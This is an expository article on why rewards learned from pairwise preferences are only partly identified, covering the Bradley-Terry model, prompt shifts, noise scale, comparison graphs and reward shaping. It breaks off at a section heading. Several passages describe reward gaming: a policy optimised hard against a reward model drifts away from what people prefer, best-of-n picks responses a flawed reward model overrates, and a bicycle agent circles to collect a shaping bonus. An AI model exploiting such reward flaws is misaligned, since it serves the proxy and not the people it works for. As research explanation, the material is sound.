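# Partial identifiability of rewards learned from pairwise preferences, and how it differs from epistemic uncertainty

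## What does a reward model learn from pairwise comparisons?

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to a language model's response to a prompt, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers train one when they want a language model to be helpful but have no formula for helpfulness. They usually train it on pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. These comparisons carry information about how much better one response is than another, but they don't determine the rewards themselves, because many different reward functions predict exactly the same choices. This is called partial identifiability. Unlike ordinary statistical error, with which it is easily confused, it doesn't shrink as people make more comparisons.

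### Prompts, responses and preference data

A prompt x is the text that a language model receives, either a single question or the whole dialogue so far. A response y is the text it produces. A policy π is the language model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). A reward model r(x, y) takes a prompt and a response and returns a real number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out these definitions and give the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it.

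A preference dataset is a list of triples (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is a prompt, y⁺ is the response the labeller preferred, and y⁻ is the one the labeller rejected. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model's training set held about 33,000 prompts. These labels are judgments, unlike the answers in a mathematics dataset. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

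### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into numbers, a developer needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a labeller prefers y to y' with probability

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0, so labellers are equally likely to prefer either of two responses with the same reward. The difference r(x, y) − r(x, y') is the reward gap.

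The model is much older than language models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that it was originally developed to rank sports teams. Each team i has a positive strength u(i), and it beats team j with probability u(i) / (u(i) + u(j)). Setting r = log u gives the formula above. The reward gap between two responses is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the labeller picks the one with the higher reward, so a gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1.

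Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A gives the steps and a warning about hot water, response B gives only the steps, and response C suggests buying a new shirt. Let their rewards be 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | Reward gap | Odds for the first | Probability that the labeller picks the first | Loss if the labeller picks the first | Loss if the labeller picks the second |
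| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A with B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| B with C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| A with C | 2 | 7.39 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |

The last two columns show the quantity that training minimises. For a dataset of triples it is the negative log-likelihood,

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which adds up, over all comparisons, how surprising the labeller's choice was under the current rewards. With equal scores, each comparison costs log 2, or about 0.693. The cost falls towards zero as the preferred response pulls ahead, and it climbs steeply when the reward model has the pair the wrong way round. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

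If labellers choose A over B with probability p and the reward model assigns the pair a reward gap of d, the expected loss per comparison is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, or d = log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.731, this gives d = 1, the true gap. Disagreement among labellers keeps this gap finite. If every labeller always picked A, the loss would keep falling as d grew.

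In practice r is a neural network, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same Bradley-Terry method. One such leaderboard used more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, or over 26,000 for each. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response. Reward modelling therefore needs a model, such as a neural network, that can apply what it learns from one response to similar ones, and the reward it gives a new response is always an extrapolation.

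The Bradley-Terry formula is a crude assumption about people. Zhao treats it as a local approximation that yields a simple loss, since real labels also reflect fatigue and disagreement about values. When the formula fails, the reward has a different meaning. Halpern and colleagues restate the result that, with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average chance of winning against a randomly drawn alternative, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. The rewards are ambiguous even when the formula describes labellers perfectly, so the shirt example assumes that it does.

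The pairwise Bradley-Terry loss is still used, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it as part of the standard approach to reward modelling.

### What developers do with the reward

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the three responses about the wine stain were the samples, the user would see A. The language model needs no further training, but Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, stress that the method's success depends critically on the quality of the reward model. A larger n raises the chance of finding a good response, but also of finding one that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it, a risk that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*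 (2026) ties to flaws in the reward model.

The other main use is policy training, which changes the language model itself. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))].

The first expectation runs over training prompts x and responses y that π generates, the second over the prompts alone. The policy π_ref is a reference, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from it on a given prompt:

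KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), with the sum over all responses y.

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The weight β > 0 sets the price of moving. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

For a single prompt the best policy has a closed form, which Zhao derives with a Lagrange multiplier:

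π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference policy gets tilted towards responses with high reward. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The best policy then gives A a probability of 0.665, B 0.245 and C 0.090. Its expected reward is 1.58 and its penalty 0.27, for a total of 1.31. Staying at the reference policy would score 1, and always answering A would score only 0.90, since the penalty for abandoning B and C altogether is log 3, or about 1.10. With β = 0.1 moving is cheap, and A gets more than 99.9 per cent of the probability.

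The penalty goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used it to keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives it two purposes: to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. An experiment in the same paper shows why the second purpose matters. The researchers trained policies under penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Mild optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

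Results like that explain the demand for reward models that also estimate how reliable each score is. If developers knew which scores to distrust, they could give them less weight during selection or training, or spend the labelling budget where it would help most.

### Unlimited data and finite data

A reward estimate can be unreliable because there were too few comparisons, or because comparisons, however many, don't provide the relevant information. Econometricians have long distinguished these problems. According to Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, studies of identification examine what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, while studies of statistical inference examine the generally weaker conclusions that follow from a finite one. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traced the idea to the economist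 Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 defined identifiability by supposing that the researcher knows the exact probability distribution of the observations. More observations reduce a statistical problem, but only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can reduce an identification problem.

In the shirt example, unlimited comparisons of A with B would show that labellers pick A with probability 0.731, so the gap is exactly 1. The gap is identified, meaning that every reward function consistent with the unlimited data gives it the same value. With only 100 comparisons, A could easily win 68 or 78 times, giving an estimated gap of 0.75 or 1.27. This spread is sampling uncertainty, which statistical inference deals with.

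Identification can be partial. Manski (1992) notes that data may fail to determine a quantity and still put bounds on it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply this idea to rewards. They treat a data source as a function from the true reward function to the data a learner would observe in the limit. If two reward functions give the same output, no amount of such data can distinguish them, and the learner may settle on either. This does no harm when both lead to the same behaviour in the application at hand.

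Machine-learning researchers mostly divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and many authors add that more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as a labeller's varying choice between the same two responses. The 0.731 in the example reflects aleatoric uncertainty. Even someone who knew the rewards exactly could not predict the next labeller's choice with certainty, and two labellers choosing independently between A and B would agree only 61 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues measured an agreement rate of about 73 per cent among the labellers who produced their training data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing measures of reward uncertainty, uses "epistemic" for uncertainty that arises from limited preference data. Researchers disagree about whether the word should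 also cover ignorance that no further comparisons could remove.

### The missing zero

Adding 10 to all three rewards in the example gives A, B and C scores of 12, 11 and 10. The gaps are still 1, 1 and 2, so labellers still pick A over B with probability 0.731 and A over C with probability 0.881, and the loss on any dataset is unchanged. A prompt shift adds any constant C(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.

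People who build reward models know that the loss does not change when the rewards shift. Ouyang and colleagues remark on this for their own loss, and they add a bias that makes the labellers' demonstrations score 0 on average. This normalisation is a convention for picking one reward function out of many equivalent ones. It fixes the average over the whole set of demonstrations, but not the average for each prompt. *OR Else* (2026) also notes in passing that the numerical zero of its own reward model's scale is not identified.

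Many methods for measuring uncertainty attach an error bar to each reward. Following earlier work, *RewardUQ* gives each response an estimated reward r(x, y), an uncertainty u(x, y), and an interval that extends a fixed multiple of u(x, y) on either side of the estimate. The most common approach is a reward ensemble, in which developers train several reward models on the same task and u(x, y) is the standard deviation of their scores for that response. In such an ensemble, one model could score responses A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 while another scores them at 12, 11 and 10. The two models make identical predictions about every comparison among these responses, but their rewards for each response differ by 10.

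## Which reward functions can comparisons not tell apart?

The two ensemble members with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 12, 11, 10 differ by 10 on every response. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and a developer knows how often they prefer each response to every other, adding the same constant to every score is the only change that comparisons cannot detect. Real preference data often violate these assumptions.

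### The shift and its converse

Let r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x) be a reward function r with a prompt shift added. As in the shirt example, the constant cancels from the gap between any two responses to the same prompt:

r'(x, y) − r'(x, y') = r(x, y) + C(x) − r(x, y') − C(x) = r(x, y) − r(x, y').

So r and r' give the same likelihood to every dataset, however large. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the model underdetermined for this reason. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that r and r' also make the same best-of-n choices and have the same accuracy on pairs of responses to one prompt. A benchmark built from such pairs therefore can't reveal C either.

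The constant C can differ between prompts, because labellers normally compare responses only within a prompt. Each prompt is like a sports league whose teams never play outsiders, so adding the same number to every team's rating in that league changes no predicted result. InstructGPT's reward-model training set had about 33,000 prompts, which left about 33,000 constants free.

For the converse, suppose that r and r' both reproduce the true choice probabilities for every pair of responses to x. Let p be the probability that labellers prefer y to y'. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so only one gap d satisfies σ(d) = p, namely d = log(p / (1 − p)). Both reward functions must have this gap:

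r'(x, y) − r'(x, y') = r(x, y) − r(x, y').

Moving terms across gives

r'(x, y) − r(x, y) = r'(x, y') − r(x, y').

Each side involves only one of the two responses, and the equation holds for every pair, so r' − r has the same value for all responses to x. That value is C(x), so r' and r can differ only by a prompt shift.

A weighted sum of the rewards for one prompt is an identified quantity exactly when its weights add up to zero, because a shift adds C(x) times the total weight. The gap between A and B is identified, since its weights are 1 and −1. So is A's lead over the average of all three responses, which is 1 in the shirt example. A's own reward and the average reward are not identified.

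A weighted sum of rewards can serve as a normalisation if its weights don't sum to zero, because there is then exactly one constant that can be added to every reward to bring the sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers all such constraints. Setting C's reward to zero gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, while setting their average to zero gives 1, 0 and −1. Requiring A and B to have equal rewards would not be a normalisation, because it would falsely imply that labellers choose A and B equally often, when they prefer A 73 per cent of the time.

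The three choice probabilities determine only two independent gaps. If the gap between A and B is 1 and the gap between B and C is 1, then the gap between A and C must be 2. Comparing A with C directly adds no information about the rewards, but it tests the model. If labellers picked A over C only 75 per cent of the time, that pair would imply a gap of 1.10, and no reward function would fit all three pairs.

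### Which responses need comparing

The converse holds if the developer knows the choice probability for every pair. A weaker condition would be enough, but some condition of this sort is necessary. Suppose labellers compare A with B a million times and never see C. If rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit their choices, so do rewards of 2, 1 and 50.

Statisticians describe the requirement with a comparison graph, which has a node for each response and an edge between any two that labellers have compared. The graph is connected if a path leads from each response to every other. Gaps add up along a path, so comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine the gap between A and C. For n responses, n − 1 suitably chosen pairs are enough. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant.

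Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces the Bradley-Terry model back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. He credits Ford (1957) with observing that if no member of one group is ever compared with a member of another, there is no basis for rating members of one against members of the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that no amount of data would help in that case. Crippa and Fedchenko (2024) prove that in the Bradley-Terry model even the ranking is identified if and only if the comparison graph is connected.

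They also show that connectivity is enough only because the Bradley-Terry formula constrains the preferences further. They consider a weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity: if labellers prefer a to b and b to c, each at least half the time, then they prefer a to c at least as often as they make either of those choices. Under this assumption alone, a connected graph identifies the ranking only partially.

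Suppose labellers compare four new responses, picking E over F 90 per cent of the time, G over F 60 per cent and H over G 70 per cent. These comparisons connect all four. Under Bradley-Terry, E's reward exceeds F's by 2.20 and H's exceeds F's by 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.25, so E ranks above H. Strong stochastic transitivity alone permits either order. The Bradley-Terry ranking of E and H therefore depends on the logistic curve, and a direct comparison of the two could overturn it.

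Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical preference dataset has N responses but only N/2 comparisons. The comparison graph therefore consists of isolated pairs, each with its own prompt, and the difference in reward within each pair is identifiable. Responses that the policy generates later are not compared with any other response, so their rewards are extrapolations.

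### Finite estimates need more than a connected graph

Connectivity ensures that unlimited data would determine the gaps, but a finite dataset can still give infinite estimates. If A has won every comparison with B so far, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. The same happens when one group has won all its comparisons with another. As Hunter explains, doubling the strength of every member of the winning group then always raises the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum.

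Ford's condition rules this out. It requires that, however the responses are divided into two non-empty groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other at least once. Equivalently, in the graph with an arrow from each winner to each response it beat, a path of arrows must lead from every response to every other. Under this condition, the likelihood has a unique finite maximum once a normalisation removes the shift.

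The two conditions fail for different reasons. In the shirt example, one side wins all of the first five comparisons between A and B about 21 per cent of the time, and all of the first 20 about 0.2 per cent. More comparisons of the same pair soon make an infinite estimate finite, so it is a form of sampling uncertainty. But if labellers never see a response, no number of comparisons among the others can determine its reward.

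Bong and Rinaldo derive a condition under which Ford's requirement fails with probability at most 2/√d for d items. The condition depends on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the comparisons provide about the rewards. Each compared pair contributes to this matrix in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that labellers prefer one item to the other. A pair on which labellers split 73 to 27 has a weight of 0.197, while a pair that splits 99 to 1 has a weight of 0.0099, so a lopsided pair adds little information even when it keeps the graph connected.

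With one comparison per pair, Ford's condition fails for every pair, because the winner has never lost. If a developer fitted a separate score for each response, every estimated gap between winner and loser would be infinite. A reward model that shares parameters across responses usually can't fit all the labels this well, and early stopping or a penalty on large weights limits the gaps further.

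### The scale comes from the noise

A choice probability translates into a reward gap only because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes noise of a certain size and shape. Sun and colleagues make this explicit. In their account, each labeller perceives the reward of a response plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results. If the noise is b times as large, the formula becomes

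P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ((r(x, y) − r(x, y')) / b).

Comparisons then determine only the gap divided by the noise level b. The table lists alternatives to rewards of 2, 1 and 0 that would fit unlimited comparisons equally well.

| What the developer knows about the noise | Rewards for A, B and C that fit equally well | Changes that comparisons leave open within a prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is logistic, with b = 1 | 12, 11, 10 | Adding a constant |
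| It is logistic, with b unknown | 20, 10, 0 (if b = 10) | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
| There is none | 100, 1, 0 | Any change that preserves the order |

A second normalisation sets b = 1, which measures rewards in units of labeller noise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) do this in a footnote to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, where they observe that practitioners may divide all rewards by a temperature. This only changes the unit if the noise is the same everywhere, but if the noise varies between prompts, the fitted gaps are no longer on a common scale. A fitted gap of 1 could come from a true gap of 1 with b = 1 on an easy prompt, or a true gap of 3 with b = 3 on a confusing one.

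In the last row of the table, labellers who never err provide less information than labellers who do. If everyone always picks A over B, the developer learns that A is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) reveal cardinal information, meaning the sizes of differences, whereas noiseless ones reveal only order. They warn that this result relies very heavily on the precise form of the noise, and on unlimited data in which labellers judge every pair many times.

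The inferred reward gap also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Sun and colleagues also consider Gaussian noise, which replaces σ with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The choice probability of 0.731 then implies a gap of 0.62 instead of 1. If labellers compared only A with B and B with C, both models would fit perfectly. They would also predict similar probabilities for A against C, 0.881 under logistic noise and 0.891 under Gaussian noise. Telling the models apart would take thousands of comparisons of A with C, so in practice developers assume a shape.

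### A further freedom when the model learns a variance

Some reward models predict a spread for each response as well as a reward, in order to represent disagreement among labellers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain the motive. The Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap, so it can't distinguish two mediocre responses that everyone finds equally good from two that divide opinion. In a Gaussian reward model, the utility of response y is a normally distributed quantity with mean r(x, y) and standard deviation s(x, y). Labellers prefer y to y' with probability

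P(y ≻ y' | x) = Φ((r(x, y) − r(x, y')) / √(s(x, y)² + s(x, y')²)).

Their Proposition 1 states that adding a constant b to all the means leaves every such probability unchanged. So does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive constant c, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. Labellers then prefer A to B with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. Means of 20, 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10 give the same probability. A developer who used the standard deviation to measure disagreement would find ten times as much in the second model, even though both models make the same predictions.

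Fang and colleagues state the result with constants b and c that apply to all prompts. When labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, the same algebra allows a different b and c for each prompt. One then can't tell from preference data alone whether labellers disagree more about one prompt than about another, unless the model's form links the prompts. Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding labels that rate single responses.

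The proposition doesn't show that shifting and scaling are the only changes that leave the comparison probabilities the same, and with two or three responses they can't be. With n responses to a prompt, the model has n means and n standard deviations. Fixing the shift and the scale leaves 2n − 2 unknowns, and the n(n − 1)/2 pairs supply one probability each. Two responses give two unknowns and one probability, and three give four unknowns and three probabilities. There are at least as many probabilities as unknowns only with four or more responses, and with exactly four, labellers would have to compare all six pairs to supply enough.

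### What the form of the reward model adds

In the arguments about connectivity, each response had its own reward, unrelated to any other. A reward model instead computes rewards from features that responses share, which changes what comparisons can determine.

The linear case is the clearest. Zhu and colleagues study rewards of the form r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known vector of features and θ is a vector of weights to learn. Let zᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i. The reward gap is θᵀzᵢ, so adding a vector v to θ leaves every predicted comparison unchanged exactly when vᵀzᵢ = 0 for all i. With n comparisons, the matrix

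Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ

collects the differences. Since vᵀΣv is the average of (vᵀzᵢ)², it is zero exactly when v satisfies that condition. The vectors that do so form the null space of Σ, and they are precisely the changes to θ that the comparisons leave open.

The shirt responses can be described by three features: a constant 1, whether the response lists the steps, and whether it warns about hot water. A is then (1, 1, 1), B is (1, 1, 0) and C is (1, 0, 0). Weights of 0, 1 and 1 produce the rewards 2, 1 and 0. A minus B is (0, 0, 1), and B minus C is (0, 1, 0). The constant is the same in every response, so changing its weight shifts all three rewards equally. The comparisons therefore determine the other two weights but not the constant's.

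Shared features can also determine the relative reward of a response that no labellers have seen. A response D that only warns about hot water has features (1, 0, 1), so under the linear form its reward must exceed C's by 1. This connects D to the rest of the graph, but it relies on the assumption that a warning is worth as much without the steps as with them.

Other free directions are more troubling than the prompt shift because they can change which response wins. If we add a fourth feature for whether the response is in Spanish, but labellers have only compared English responses, the weight on Spanish is free. That weight affects the reward gap between a Spanish and an English answer to the same question. Labellers could settle it by comparing some Spanish responses with English ones, but no comparison within a prompt could settle the weight on the constant. The remaining ambiguity therefore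 depends on which pairs a developer collects.

The comparison graph is a special case of this analysis. Zhu and colleagues note that if there is one prompt and each response has its own single feature, Σ becomes the Laplacian, a standard matrix description of a graph. Its null space always contains the vector of all ones, which is the shift. If half the comparisons are A with B and half are B with C, the eigenvalues are 0, 1/2 and 3/2, and the zero corresponds to the shift. If labellers compare only A with B, the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 2, and the extra zero corresponds to C's free reward.

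### What a neural network does with the freedom

A neural network has to output a number for each response, so its rewards always include some C(x). Suppose y⁺ beat y⁻ in one comparison and the current gap between their rewards is d. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(d)) with respect to the reward of y⁺ and 1 − σ(d) with respect to the reward of y⁻. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of y⁺ and lowers the reward of y⁻ by the same amount. If every response had its own score, the average score for a prompt would never change. A reward model that started near zero would end at 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, and one that started near 5 would end at 6, 5 and 4.

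Real networks share parameters, so a training step that adjusts the gaps for one prompt also shifts the levels of many other prompts. These shifts are side effects, because the loss does not depend on the levels. If the last layer adds the same bias to every score, the bias cancels from every gap, and the loss's derivative with respect to it is exactly zero. The bias then stays at its initial value unless weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, pulls it towards zero.

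A developer can also choose the level. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss for each comparison, which pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. If the penalty is small enough to leave the gaps almost unchanged, and labellers compare all three pairs of shirt responses equally often, the rewards settle near 1, 0 and −1. If they compare only A with B and A with C, the rewards settle near 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. All three rewards are about 0.25 lower because the developer collected different pairs, although the labellers' preferences are the same.

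Networks trained on the same comparisons can also differ by more than a prompt shift. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue. A prompt shift can't change a best-of-n choice, so these models must disagree about the reward gaps between responses. Some of the disagreement may come from near-ties among the 16 responses. The rest could come from too few comparisons or from features that never differed within a compared pair. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

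## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best-of-n choice. Developers also use rewards to train policies, so they need to know which reward functions lead to the same best policy. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked this out for tasks with many steps, where an agent's choices affect which choices it faces later. In the simplest case, a language model answers one prompt, and adding a constant to all the rewards for that prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. In longer tasks, or with less informative comparisons, similar ambiguities can reverse what the best policy does.

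### States, actions and returns

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task with several steps. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then moves to a next state s', with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s'). Such a move is a transition. Some tasks have terminal states, which the agent never leaves and where it earns nothing more. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and its return is

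G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. In tasks that are sure to end, γ may equal 1.

A policy gives each action a probability in each state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Positive scaling, which multiplies the reward R by a positive number c, multiplies every return by c, so the same policies stay optimal.

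### Potential shaping

Developers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, but these can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions with a goal just past the last one. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discount. Riding straight from the first position to the goal earns 97. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three moves towards the last position. Riding straight now earns 106, but one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this for ever. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which a bicycle-riding agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because the experimenters had rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away.

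The remedy is to subtract for every retreat the amount that the developer adds for an advance. We can do this by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, giving the goal a potential of 9, and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move. Riding straight then still has a return of 106, and a ride with one step back has a return of 104. Under the original rewards, these returns were 97 and 95. Both have risen by 9, so the step back still lowers the return by 2.

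In general, potential shaping replaces R with

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Over the first n steps of a trajectory, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes. If γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. The new return is therefore G − Φ(s₀). Without a discount, the same holds if the task always ends and terminal states have a potential of zero. (In the bicycle example, subtracting 9 from every potential achieves this without changing the bonus for any move.)

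Every trajectory from a given state therefore loses the same amount, so every policy's expected return from that state falls by that amount. The optimal policies stay optimal, and a policy whose expected return was 2 below the optimum is still 2 below it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result and a converse in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The converse is that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than positive scaling and potential shaping may make a worse policy look best. It applies when a developer doesn't know how actions affect the state, and a developer who does know can allow more changes.

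### Changes that are safe in a known environment

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to either of two states, and the rewards for the two transitions are 0 and 2. Changing these rewards to −4 and 6 leaves the best policy unchanged, because the agent can't choose between the two outcomes and the expected reward is still 1. Skalse and colleagues use the term S'-redistribution, where S' is the random next state, for any change to the rewards of an action's outcomes that keeps the action's expected reward the same.

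The change is safe only while the probabilities stay the same. If the first outcome becomes nine times as likely as the second, the expected reward is 0.2 under the original rewards and −3 under the altered ones. A reward function learned in one environment can therefore be wrong in another, and Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large.

They also describe every change that leaves the set of optimal policies as it was in a given environment. A new reward function R' qualifies if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

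E[R'(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward function. Ψ turns out to be the highest expected return that an agent can get from each state under R'. The condition therefore means that the old optimal actions achieve this maximum and all other actions fall short of it. Positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution are all special cases of these optimality-preserving transformations.

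A very wide class of reward changes leaves the best policy unchanged. When the only choice is among the shirt responses A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, any new rewards qualify if A's is still the highest, such as 2, −100 and 1.9. But these new rewards rank C above B, which matters if training fails to find A. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best. Potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution all preserve this ranking.

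### When ambiguity is harmless

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on both the data and what the developer does with the reward. Skalse and colleagues write f(R) for the unlimited data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) for the result a developer wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity of the data is harmless for that use exactly when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all reward functions R₁ and R₂.

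The ambiguity between shirt rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and shirt rewards of 12, 11 and 10 doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because A has the highest reward in both sets. But if the developer releases a response only when its reward exceeds 5, A fails under the first set and passes under the second. The same data are therefore enough to select a response but not to apply this threshold.

If two reward functions give the same intermediate quantity, any result a developer derives from that quantity alone will also be the same for both.

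Skalse and colleagues work out how ambiguous the reward remains under many data sources. Some sources are behaviour generated by a policy. An optimal policy always takes the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage relative to optimal play, so it takes better actions more often. A maximum-causal-entropy policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Other sources are comparisons between trajectories or trajectory fragments, and noisy comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula with returns in place of rewards. The table gives the results for a fixed environment with a known discount.

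| What the learner observes without limit | Reward changes that the data leave open | Enough to find optimal behaviour in the same environment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | New rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
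| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from starting states | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; new rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least positive scaling and new rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
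| Error-free preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; positive scaling; new rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |

In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, including the reward's zero point, because fragments can have any length, even zero. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so if labellers prefer a single transition to it with probability p, that transition's reward is log(p / (1 − p)), in units of labeller noise. Preference datasets for language models don't normally contain comparisons with an empty fragment.

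For error-free comparisons, the ambiguity depends on the environment. Suppose an agent in a single state can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 1.9, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Taking the lesser action twice yields 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so labellers are indifferent between that and taking the better action once. Their indifference fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so the rewards are determined up to a positive scale factor. In environments without such ties, the order of the fragments may constrain the sizes of the rewards only loosely.

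### One constant or one for each prompt

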